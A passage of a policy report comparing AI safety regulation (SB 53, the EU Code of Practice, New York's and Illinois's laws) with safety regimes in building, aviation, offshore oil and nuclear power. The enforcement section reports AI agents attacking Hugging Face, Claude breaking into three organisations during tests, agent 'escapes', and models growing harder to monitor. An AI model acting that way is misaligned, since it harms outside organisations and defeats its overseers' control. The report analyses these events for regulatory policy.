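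Even if Celotex had marketed its insulation honestly, its test would not have justified approving the wall at Grenfell. The company had tested the insulation behind cement-based panels, and the result applied only to that combination. Anyone who compared the details of the test with the plans should have noticed that the planned wall was different.

Nobody properly checked the cladding on Grenfell Tower before the fire in 2017. The project's fire engineers, Exova, wrote in a 2013 draft report that the refurbishment would have no adverse effect on the external spread of fire. They said a later version would confirm this, but they never wrote it. The architect and the contractors each assumed that somebody else was checking the cladding, and the local council's building inspectors issued a completion certificate in 2016.

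The inquiry's first report, in 2019, had already concluded that the walls broke the regulations because they actively helped the fire to spread. So the law's open wording was strict enough to forbid this cladding. The law failed because people treated narrower guidance as the whole of it, and because an authoritative judgement on what "adequately" required came two years after the fire.

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new tall blocks of flats, replacing an open standard with something close to a prescriptive rule. Updating the guidance, Approved Document B, is taking longer. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) lists recommendations for the update as due in 2027, ten years after the fire.

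New Zealand had a less deadly version of the same problem. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes how the country replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that came into force in 1993, hoping to encourage innovation and efficiency. Walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and builders could choose how. Many chose new kinds of cladding that left little room for water to drain or dry out. Councils and private certifiers approved the houses, and thousands of them rotted. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the financial liability at NZ$11.3 billion.

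The political scientist Peter May argued in a 2003 article that the new code gave builders flexibility without making anyone sufficiently accountable for the results. But Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, question whether performance-based law was to blame. Other changes at the time included a fashion for houses without eaves and the use of untreated timber, which rots faster when wet. The government seems to have thought the approach was worth keeping. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the system that replaced the failed one in 2004 was more conservative but still performance-based.

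### The 737 MAX and what "compliant" meant

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions.

To sell the aircraft, Boeing had to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design complied with federal safety rules. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

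*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how a dangerous system, MCAS, attracted little attention. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have led to closer scrutiny, and allowed it to act on data from a single sensor. At a meeting in 2013, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would reduce certification work and pilot training. In 2016, another such employee asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty data, the problems behind both crashes. Boeing didn't properly resolve the questions, and nobody passed them on to the FAA.

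In a simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than 10 seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance let manufacturers assume that a pilot would react within four seconds. Boeing could therefore satisfy the guidance while basing its safety argument on an assumption it had reason to doubt.

After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's staff took this as clear evidence that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Rappler reported that Republicans on the committee rejected that conclusion and pointed to changes already under way.

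The staff's inference is a little hasty. If the FAA approved the aircraft because Boeing withheld information, its approval is weak evidence of how good the rules were. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. But the staff acknowledge that no rule required Boeing to share the 10-second result with the FAA or its customers. Congress tried to close that gap in the law in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

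### Vague rules, lies and absent inspectors

Each disaster had several causes, and people tend to blame the one that suits their argument. In the case of Grenfell, someone who wants precise rules can blame the word "adequately", while someone who thinks the rules were fine can blame Celotex's hidden boards. The table separates these causes as far as the evidence allows.

| Case | What the rules or guidance left open | Dishonesty or concealment | Weak oversight |
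|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Fairly little, since the point of a safety case was to find and deal with such hazards | BAE Systems did not disclose how much work remained | The adviser signed off reports it had not read; the ministry rated the hazard tolerable |
| Richmond | Whether safeguards had to work | Not prominent in the board's findings | Few thorough inspections, and no approval needed |
| Grenfell | Guidance accepted a small surface test as evidence about a whole wall | Manufacturers manipulated or withheld test results | The council certified the building |
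| New Zealand homes | How builders should keep water out | Not a main explanation | Councils and private certifiers approved unproven designs |
| 737 MAX | Pilots' assumed reaction time, and whether Boeing had to share its test result | Boeing withheld information about MCAS | The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees |

We can judge how much the specification gap mattered by asking what would have happened if everyone had been honest and every inspector diligent. The Nimrod would probably not have flown with that hazard, because a competent reader would have seen how much of the safety case was unfinished. Honesty would have helped much less at Richmond, where inspectors could have confirmed that the hazard analysis existed without having clear grounds to reject it. Grenfell falls between these two cases, because truthful manufacturers would have alarmed many buyers, but a designer could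 still have read the guidance as accepting a dangerous panel. If Boeing had been honest, the FAA would have had a chance to question the four-second assumption, although the FAA's own guidance supported it.

So only the Richmond case, and perhaps the leaky homes case, comes close to showing that an open rule can cause an accident on its own. In the rest, open wording mainly made other failures easier to commit and harder to notice. A manufacturer gains more from a flattering test when buyers treat it as proof of legal compliance. A tired official can more easily approve a long document if the rules don't define what would make it inadequate.

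SB 53's framework duty is weaker than most of these rules. English law required walls to resist fire adequately, so an inspector who understood the cladding could have rejected it before contractors installed it. California officials have no comparable legal ground for rejecting a weak framework.

### Piper Alpha and the safety cases that may have worked

Inquiries examine only failures, so a hazard that a safety case caught in time leaves little public record. Almost any file will also look careless to investigators who already know which of the hazards listed in it killed people. The committee's staff themselves noted how much safer flying had become over the two decades before the 737 MAX crashes, and manufacturers' employees did some of the FAA's checking throughout that time.

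The best-known attempt to use safety cases across an industry followed a disaster under the older system. On 6 July 1988 gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use" (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

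The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations of 1992 put this into law. An operator commits an offence if it runs an installation before the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, has accepted its safety case. Cullen also had offshore safety transferred to HSE from the energy department, whose responsibilities included promoting oil production.

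HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimated that the average risk to an individual worker had fallen by about 70%, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. But the estimate used a sample of figures from the operating companies, and companies can underestimate risks that they would like to be low, as the German banks did.

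The spending figures are stronger evidence that companies changed their platforms as well as their documents. Carrying out all of Cullen's recommendations cost the industry £2.3–2.6 billion, and about 80% of that went on hardware. More specific rules also required some equipment, such as emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, so not all of this spending was due to safety cases.

For a long time, hardly anyone tested whether the regime had made a difference. Acheampong and colleagues tried to, using records of hydrocarbon releases, the leaks of oil and gas that can start a fire like Piper Alpha's. Leaks are common enough to count, and DNV's *Major incident descriptions* (2017) mentions more than 4,000 in British waters since the disaster. Energy Voice reported that, after allowing for the age and type of installation, the researchers found that releases fell by an average of 3.2% a year between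 1995 and 2011. That is a fall of about 40% over the 16 years.

Energy Voice attributed the fall to the safety-case regime, but the evidence is only moderate. The regime covered every British installation, so there was no comparison group without safety cases. The data also start after the regulations came in, and equipment and industry habits were changing at the same time. British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, which is encouraging, but such disasters were rare before then too.

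*Safety Cases* (Habli, 2020) sets out questions that researchers on safety cases still have to answer, such as how a safety case is supposed to make a system safer, step by step, and which research methods could show whether it does.

The offshore rules and the Nimrod's rules used the same basic method, so the method alone can't explain why the offshore rules seem to have worked better. A likely reason is that an offshore operator has to satisfy an outside regulator that can keep its platform shut. The Nimrod's safety case mainly needed approval from the ministry that wanted the aircraft to fly, which was advised by a contractor that hadn't read the reports.

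## Can official guidance raise the standard without becoming the new minimum?

Official guidance can raise the standard without becoming the new minimum if firms that follow it still owe a broader legal duty and a regulator is prepared to enforce that duty. Otherwise people tend to treat the guidance as the whole law, as builders did with the fire guidance before Grenfell.

Road safety offers a simple example of how guidance works. In Britain, driving without due care and attention is an offence, but the statute sets no minimum distance from the car in front. The Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads. Ignoring this advice is not in itself an offence, but a prosecutor can use it as evidence of careless driving.

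Guidance on AI works in much the same way. It spells out what an open-ended duty requires, and officials can usually revise it faster than a legislature can amend a statute. It doesn't bind firms directly, so they follow it mainly because it makes compliance with the duty easier to prove.

### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out four short duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice expands them into ten commitments, each divided into measures. The table gives some examples, based on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

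| Duty in Article 55 | Some of what the Code adds |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Lighter tests at set points during development, a full assessment before release, and free access for independent evaluators afterwards |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Written scenarios for each risk, estimates of likelihood and severity, and a decision on whether the risks are acceptable |
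| Track and report serious incidents | Fixed deadlines, the shortest being two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure |
| Ensure adequate cybersecurity | Digital and physical controls on access until the provider publishes the model or retires it |

The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face fits that category much better than it fits SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

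Commitment 4 covers whether a model is safe enough, the question that SB 53 leaves most open. A provider must explain in its framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It needs measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its models haven't reached. It can base the tiers on what a model can do, how the model tends to behave, or how much harm the provider expects.

The provider must then add a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, new abilities may emerge later, and users may get around the safeguards. It may continue developing or releasing the model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing for that margin. If it doesn't judge them acceptable, or soon won't, it must respond, for example by restricting use, strengthening the safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks.

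Suppose a provider requires strong filters once a model raises novices' test scores by 20 percentage points, the threshold in the substantial framework described earlier. It subtracts six points because its testers may not have found everything the model can do, so the filters become compulsory at 14. (These numbers are invented.) A new model raises scores by 15 points. The provider can't release it until it has added the filters and reassessed the risk. Under the thin framework, senior staff could have decided that 15 was fine.

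The Code narrows the specification gap mainly by making providers justify their own numbers to a regulator. It doesn't set the 20 points or the six, so another provider could choose 40 and one. But that provider would have to justify those choices in its framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it. It must also forecast when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, and review at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. California's officials receive no comparable explanation and have no clear power to object to one.

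### What a signature is worth

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing also reduces paperwork and gives providers more legal certainty. The European Commission adds that it will concentrate on checking whether signatories keep to the Code. (It promised to be lenient with signatories that needed time to implement it.)

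Signing the Code doesn't fully protect a provider, because under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A formal European standard would protect providers more by giving them a legal presumption that they comply.

A provider that doesn't sign the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. So the Code may still influence how companies that refuse to sign it explain their compliance.

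The Commission's list from spring 2026 has 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others are smaller companies that probably don't make models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter matters little to them. xAI signed only that chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No major Chinese developer appears on the list.

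Meta refused to sign the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. If the Code does go beyond the Act, it raised the standard above the legal minimum, as its supporters wanted. But companies can't be forced to accept the extra duties, and signatories can withdraw at any time.

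### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives it as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

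One set of requests covered how providers secure their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Mätzler writes that the office expects providers to have signed the Code by now or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If officials do expect this, the Code is already nearly the normal standard.

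Companies that signed still faced questions. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had demanded information from two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, and from several Chinese companies, according to *KI-Angriffe*, a report by the German news agency dpa. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had broken into three organisations during tests after a partner misconfigured the environment.

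The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

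Any proceedings will have to settle whether the Act covers models in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission's spokesperson replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Commission seems to have the better argument about these models, because Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks that arise from development.

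Under the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to continue development only while the risks were acceptable, so the Commission can also ask what criteria they set before the tests and whether anyone applied them. Breaking this promise would not automatically violate the Act, but the company would then need another way to show that it had met Article 55.

The AI Office may lack the staff to pursue such questions very far. In July a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more. By October the office had about 125, according to The New Indian Express, which also reported that the EU had waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls. The signatories of an open letter that Uuk summarises complain that the most demanding duties depend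 on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to independently check claims about computing power and test results.

### Four other designs

Norway's offshore oil industry has used official guidance for decades. The binding regulations mostly describe what equipment and procedures must achieve. Non-binding guidelines name standards that satisfy the regulations, many of which the industry helped to write. A company that follows a named standard can normally assume that it has complied. If it prefers another solution, it must be able to document that the alternative also meets the requirement. For instance, an operator that wanted to replace a recommended fire-pump system with a new kind of water mist would have to show that the mist controlled fires well enough.

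Norwegian companies also have to reduce risk further after they have met the specific requirements, unless the cost would be significantly disproportionate to the benefit. This makes it harder for a company to treat a recommended standard as the end of its duty. But someone still has to enforce that duty, and Norway's auditor general concluded in 2019 that the safety regulator's supervision had often had limited effect, partly because the regulator didn't always check that companies had fixed the problems it found.

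Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law contains a safe harbour, which protects companies from some liability if they follow a named standard. If customers sue a company for inadequate security after their data is stolen, the company can defend itself by proving that it had a written security programme and followed it. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. When the framework changes, the company has a year to update its programme.

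Ohio's legislators wrote that they intended to give companies an incentive to improve, not to create a minimum standard. There is little evidence on whether this worked, and courts have hardly tested the defence. A similar safe harbour for AI would carry an extra danger if it were based on a weak standard. Developers that comply only minimally with SB 53 still have to fear negligence claims, and the safe harbour would remove that fear.

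New York's amended law includes a safe harbour, but only for reporting incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the state's new office can designate federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer that chooses to follow them counts as complying. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates New York's.

The office, called DIGIT, can write binding rules, which the EU's experts could not. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The amendments did little to make the safety duties more specific, but they authorized the office to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. The office may also consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks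 or publish more information after incidents. Large developers have to pay its running costs.

DIGIT doesn't appear to have proposed any rules about safety frameworks yet. It has opened a registration portal, and under its guidance, summaries of internal risk assessments are due 30 days after each quarter ends, as The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports. A new state-backed centre at Binghamton University is due to help DIGIT review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If the reviewers find that every developer describes its thresholds too vaguely to check, DIGIT could require them to state numbers. Requiring a particular number would be legally riskier, since the act only requires developers to describe how they handle thresholds.

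DIGIT's parent department has written more demanding rules before. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation let banks and insurers design their programmes around their own risk assessments, but it also required specific protections, such as a second proof of identity when staff logged in from outside the firm's network. A firm could use an alternative if its security chief approved it in writing as at least reasonably equivalent. The department tightened the regulation in 2023.

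SB 53 refers developers to "industry-consensus best practices", but no public body in California decides which practices count. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes technical reports on testing and safeguards, and a developer might reasonably treat these reports as the consensus. But with so few large developers, one or two can prevent a consensus by not adopting a costly practice.

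| Design | Who supplies the detail | Advantage of following it | What a firm must do if it departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Easier proof of compliance | Show that its other measures are adequate |
| Norwegian offshore rules | The regulator, often by naming industry standards | It can normally assume that it complies | Document that its own solution meets the requirement |
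| Ohio's cybersecurity law | Bodies that publish recognised frameworks | A defence against some lawsuits | Nothing, but it loses the defence |
| New York's RAISE Act | DIGIT, if it writes rules | It avoids a violation | A binding rule would allow no departure unless it included one |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly the developers | None | Nothing, if its framework still describes its approach |

### When guidance becomes a ceiling

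The economic model described earlier helps explain why guidance can make careful companies do less. The company that faced a $40 million penalty spent $19.7 million because it was very unsure about the standard. If guidance makes it much more certain that the standard is $10 million, its spending falls to $14.1 million. A company so uncertain that it had given up and spent nothing would raise its spending to $14.1 million.

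Guidance therefore tends to make anxious companies spend less and discouraged ones spend more. To keep the anxious company spending as much as before, the guidance would have to set the standard at nearly $16 million. If officials only write down the standard most companies already expect, the most careful companies will probably do less.

American employment law shows how companies can give too much weight to a number in guidance. Under federal guidelines from 1978, agencies generally treat a hiring test as having a discriminatory effect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 60% of men passed, for example, the threshold for women would be 48%. The guidelines also warned that smaller differences could matter. But when Manish Raghavan and colleagues reviewed hiring software companies in 2020, several said they tested their products against the four-fifths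 rule. Software that barely passes this test could still treat women unfairly.

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* considers these guidelines a useful attempt to combine legal and technical knowledge, and is more worried about what happens without them. When no public body specifies what a law requires, companies have to work it out and document their answers themselves. Courts and regulators then look at those documents because they have nothing else, so the companies end up setting the standards for their own systems. The essay mostly discusses AI used in areas such as hiring and public benefits, but the argument applies at least as well to SB 53.

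The essay sensibly proposes testing a rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. SB 53's framework duty largely fails this test. The Code partly passes, because although the provider chooses the levels, the AI Office can check whether it has measurable tiers, safety margins and independent evaluators. Norway's rules do better, because an inspector can compare an operator's equipment with a named standard.

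Companies can influence guidance that they don't write. Independent experts drafted the Code, but model providers had their own workshops with the drafters, and Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected to this as privileged access. Excluding the companies altogether would have been a mistake, because they know the most about their models. Just Security recommends having technical and legal staff draft rules together so that regulators understand a requirement well enough to challenge a company's interpretation of it. This would help, but companies would still have an incentive to keep the wording loose.

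Regular revision should keep guidance current. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years and can issue further guidance in between. But two years is a long time in AI, and the Commission has to invite existing signatories to sign a stricter version because it can't impose one on them. A provider that refused would probably face more questions, but if several large providers refused together, the Commission could hesitate.

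"State of the art" clauses can raise the standard between revisions. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor, Germany's constitutional court contrasted them with clauses that refer to generally accepted technical rules. Under those rules, officials only have to find out what most practitioners do, so the law always lags behind the best technology. A "state of the art" clause moves the standard to the front of technical development, but officials then have to take sides when experts disagree.

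SB 53's "industry-consensus best practices" resemble the first of those phrases, while the Code often requires state-of-the-art methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice. If one developer found a much better way to uncover a model's hidden abilities, the AI Office could ask the other signatories why they weren't using it. In California, developers could reply that the method wasn't yet the consensus. For the Code's approach to work, the AI Office needs experts who can recognise the better method, and providers need to publish or share it. A developer might keep a good method secret to avoid raising the standard for itself.

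Officials can respond to open-ended wording with more guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets only one of the code's ten commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. It considers the commitment's wording and purpose, related law, and practice in other safety-critical industries, and it includes a detailed checklist. Interpreting a commitment by its purpose makes minimal compliance harder. The checklist will help companies that don't know where to start, but some may do only what is on it. McBarnet and Whelan similarly found that companies respond to broad principles by asking for detail.

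Making companies justify departures is a further safeguard, but a provider that follows a weak standard exactly never has to explain why it didn't do more. Norway deals with this through its separate duty to reduce risk further. Article 55 could work in a similar way, because its duty to mitigate systemic risks applies to signatories too, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that they have met it. The AI Office has yet to tell a signatory publicly that following the Code was not enough. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it may have to decide whether to say so.

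## Which audits, rewards and penalties move firms beyond the minimum?

The evidence is strongest for audits, mainly those where the firm neither chooses nor pays its auditor. Even these audits seem to bring the worst firms closer to the legal minimum without moving any firm beyond it. Reward programmes have often admitted firms that didn't deserve the reward, and California's fines are too small to justify much safety work on their own. American nuclear operators seem to have gone beyond their legal duties by reviewing each other, but under conditions that AI developers mostly don't share.

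### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. The system had strict formal safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the work.

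In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

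Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles from their boilers. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut this by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the false readings came largely from the incentives rather than from a few bad auditors.

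The plants under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, with most of the improvement in water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, apparently because they were the ones likely to face severe penalties in practice. The regulator had threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where emissions were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than 1.5 times the limit.

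The pollution result is less certain than the result about false readings. It falls by almost half when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of measurements, though they had good reasons to think those measurements were genuine. They also can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them as a package. (Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began.)

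Honest audits therefore made Gujarat's existing penalties work better. But they gave plants that already met the limit no reason to do more, so audits like these can move firms beyond today's minimum only if somebody also raises it.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois's SB 315 will require large AI developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. The table compares its rules, as the Illinois General Assembly enacted them, with both systems in Gujarat.

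| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, but payment can't depend on the result |
| Restrictions on auditors | State certificate; three years in a row at most | State certificate; random assignment | Proven competence and no financial interest in the developer; no certificate or time limit |
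| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, in theory | Colleges that repeat 20% of the readings | Nobody routinely |
| What the auditor measures | Pollution against legal limits | Pollution against legal limits | Compliance with the statute's framework and reporting duties |

The developer can't pay for a favourable result, but it can hire a more agreeable auditor next year. The lead auditor has to sign the report and the developer has to publish it, with redactions, so a lenient audit could damage a good auditor's reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in markets with few auditors, but note that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough.

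Even an honest auditor would have a narrow job. The report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the statute's requirements, which include following its own framework. If the framework says the developer "may" consult outside experts, the auditor will find that it complied whether or not it consulted any. The auditor can recommend better ways to ensure compliance, but the statute doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the safeguards are good enough. Illinois's auditors can also mention vague passages but don't have to, whereas California's abandoned audit would have made auditors list the passages that were too unclear to check.

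The most promising provision calls for a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how the developer empowers the senior staff responsible for them. Under this provision, an auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety has never managed to delay a release.

Auditors are allowed to see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents, although the developer can make them read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The state appears to be entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report, so officials might miss the evidence they need to bring a case.

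Illinois may also struggle to find enough auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the profession the statute describes doesn't exist yet. Gujarat's experiment, by contrast, could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year. Because there are only a few large AI developers, an auditor could also depend on one client for much of its income.

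Legislators could fix some of this fairly easily. Illinois already makes large developers pay the state's costs of running the law, and those fees could also pay for state-assigned auditors. Changing auditors every year would waste a lot of time in such a complicated field, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in cases like this. Rechecking the results might be easier than in Gujarat, because a factory's emissions vary from day to day, while a developer can keep a frozen copy of a model so that a second team can repeat the test.

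### How prosecutors recognise a paper programme

American prosecutors have to judge whether a company's compliance programme is real when they decide whether to charge the company and how severely to punish it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three basic questions: whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it "earnestly and in good faith" with adequate resources and authority, and whether it works in practice.

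These questions would be useful for AI frameworks too. An investigator could ask whether the developer's biology test would catch a dangerous model, whether the safety team got the computing power it requested, and what staff did the last time an alert went off, and could find the answers in budgets, emails and decision records. The answers could all be bad even if the developer's written framework is excellent.

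WLF (2026), a legal foundation that usually favours business, explains that prosecutors also consider whether a company learned from misconduct elsewhere in its industry. A developer that didn't check its own test environments after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would struggle to show that it had learned from that incident.

But prosecutors normally ask these questions after they suspect a crime, when they can demand documents and interview staff. An official reading a developer's framework before anything has gone wrong has far less information. There is also little evidence on whether programmes that satisfy prosecutors prevent more misconduct than those that don't.

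The department also rewards companies that report their own misconduct. Under a March 2026 policy, they may avoid criminal charges or pay much lower penalties, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). If they also cooperate fully, the department won't require an outside monitor. SB 53 offers developers no comparable leniency for admitting that they broke their frameworks, and adding it would be sensible. Waiving the monitor is harder to defend, since a monitor is one of the few people who could find out whether the company's new programme works.

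### Rewards for firms that promise more

Since 1982, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, has rewarded workplaces through its Voluntary Protection Programs. A site applies, officials visit it, and if they approve its safety system they take it off the list for routine inspections. OSHA has long pointed out that members' injury rates are about half their industries' averages. But a site generally needs a below-average rate to get in. (Basketball players are also taller than average, and not because they joined a team.)

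GAO found in 2009 that the number of sites in the programme had more than doubled in five years, but that OSHA's controls weren't good enough to ensure that only qualified sites took part. Some sites stayed in after fatal accidents, with no record that officials had checked whether they still qualified. OSHA also had no proper way to measure what the programme achieved.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a similar programme called Performance Track from 2000 to 2009. Members had to have a good compliance record and set environmental goals beyond what the law required. In return they got publicity, fewer routine inspections and some lighter paperwork. In 2007 the EPA's inspector general examined 30 members and found that only two had met all their commitments. Most of the 30 did better than their industries on compliance and toxic releases, but some did worse.

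Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash later studied the members and concluded that they stood out more for their interest in recognition and in contact with the government than for their environmental performance. This is a serious problem for any reward scheme that relies on applications, because the firms most eager to apply may be those with the best public relations staff rather than the best environmental performance.

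A state could offer careful AI developers similar rewards, but it would first have to impose requirements that developers would want relaxed. SB 53 has no routine inspections, so California can't promise fewer of them. A state would also need a way to identify careful developers without relying on the developers' own documents.

### Nuclear operators reviewing each other

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It concluded that the industry and its regulator had come to equate meeting the rules with being safe. The rules were so long and complicated that following them took attention away from safety. The commission thought only "an absorbing concern with safety" would make plants safe.

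The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. It sets standards that go beyond the government's. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other operators, spend about two weeks at a plant and rate it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but its president reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its rating. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs the operator money.

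In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how this worked. The title refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident could end the whole industry. At Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, pressure from peers worked only after the regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

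Emergency reactor shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. This is encouraging, but every operator had joined INPO, so there was no comparison group. Over the same period, the government also tightened its own rules and operators gained experience. Peer reviewers can also miss serious problems. Both INPO and the regulator failed to notice acid eating deep into the reactor lid at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant until workers found the damage in 2002.

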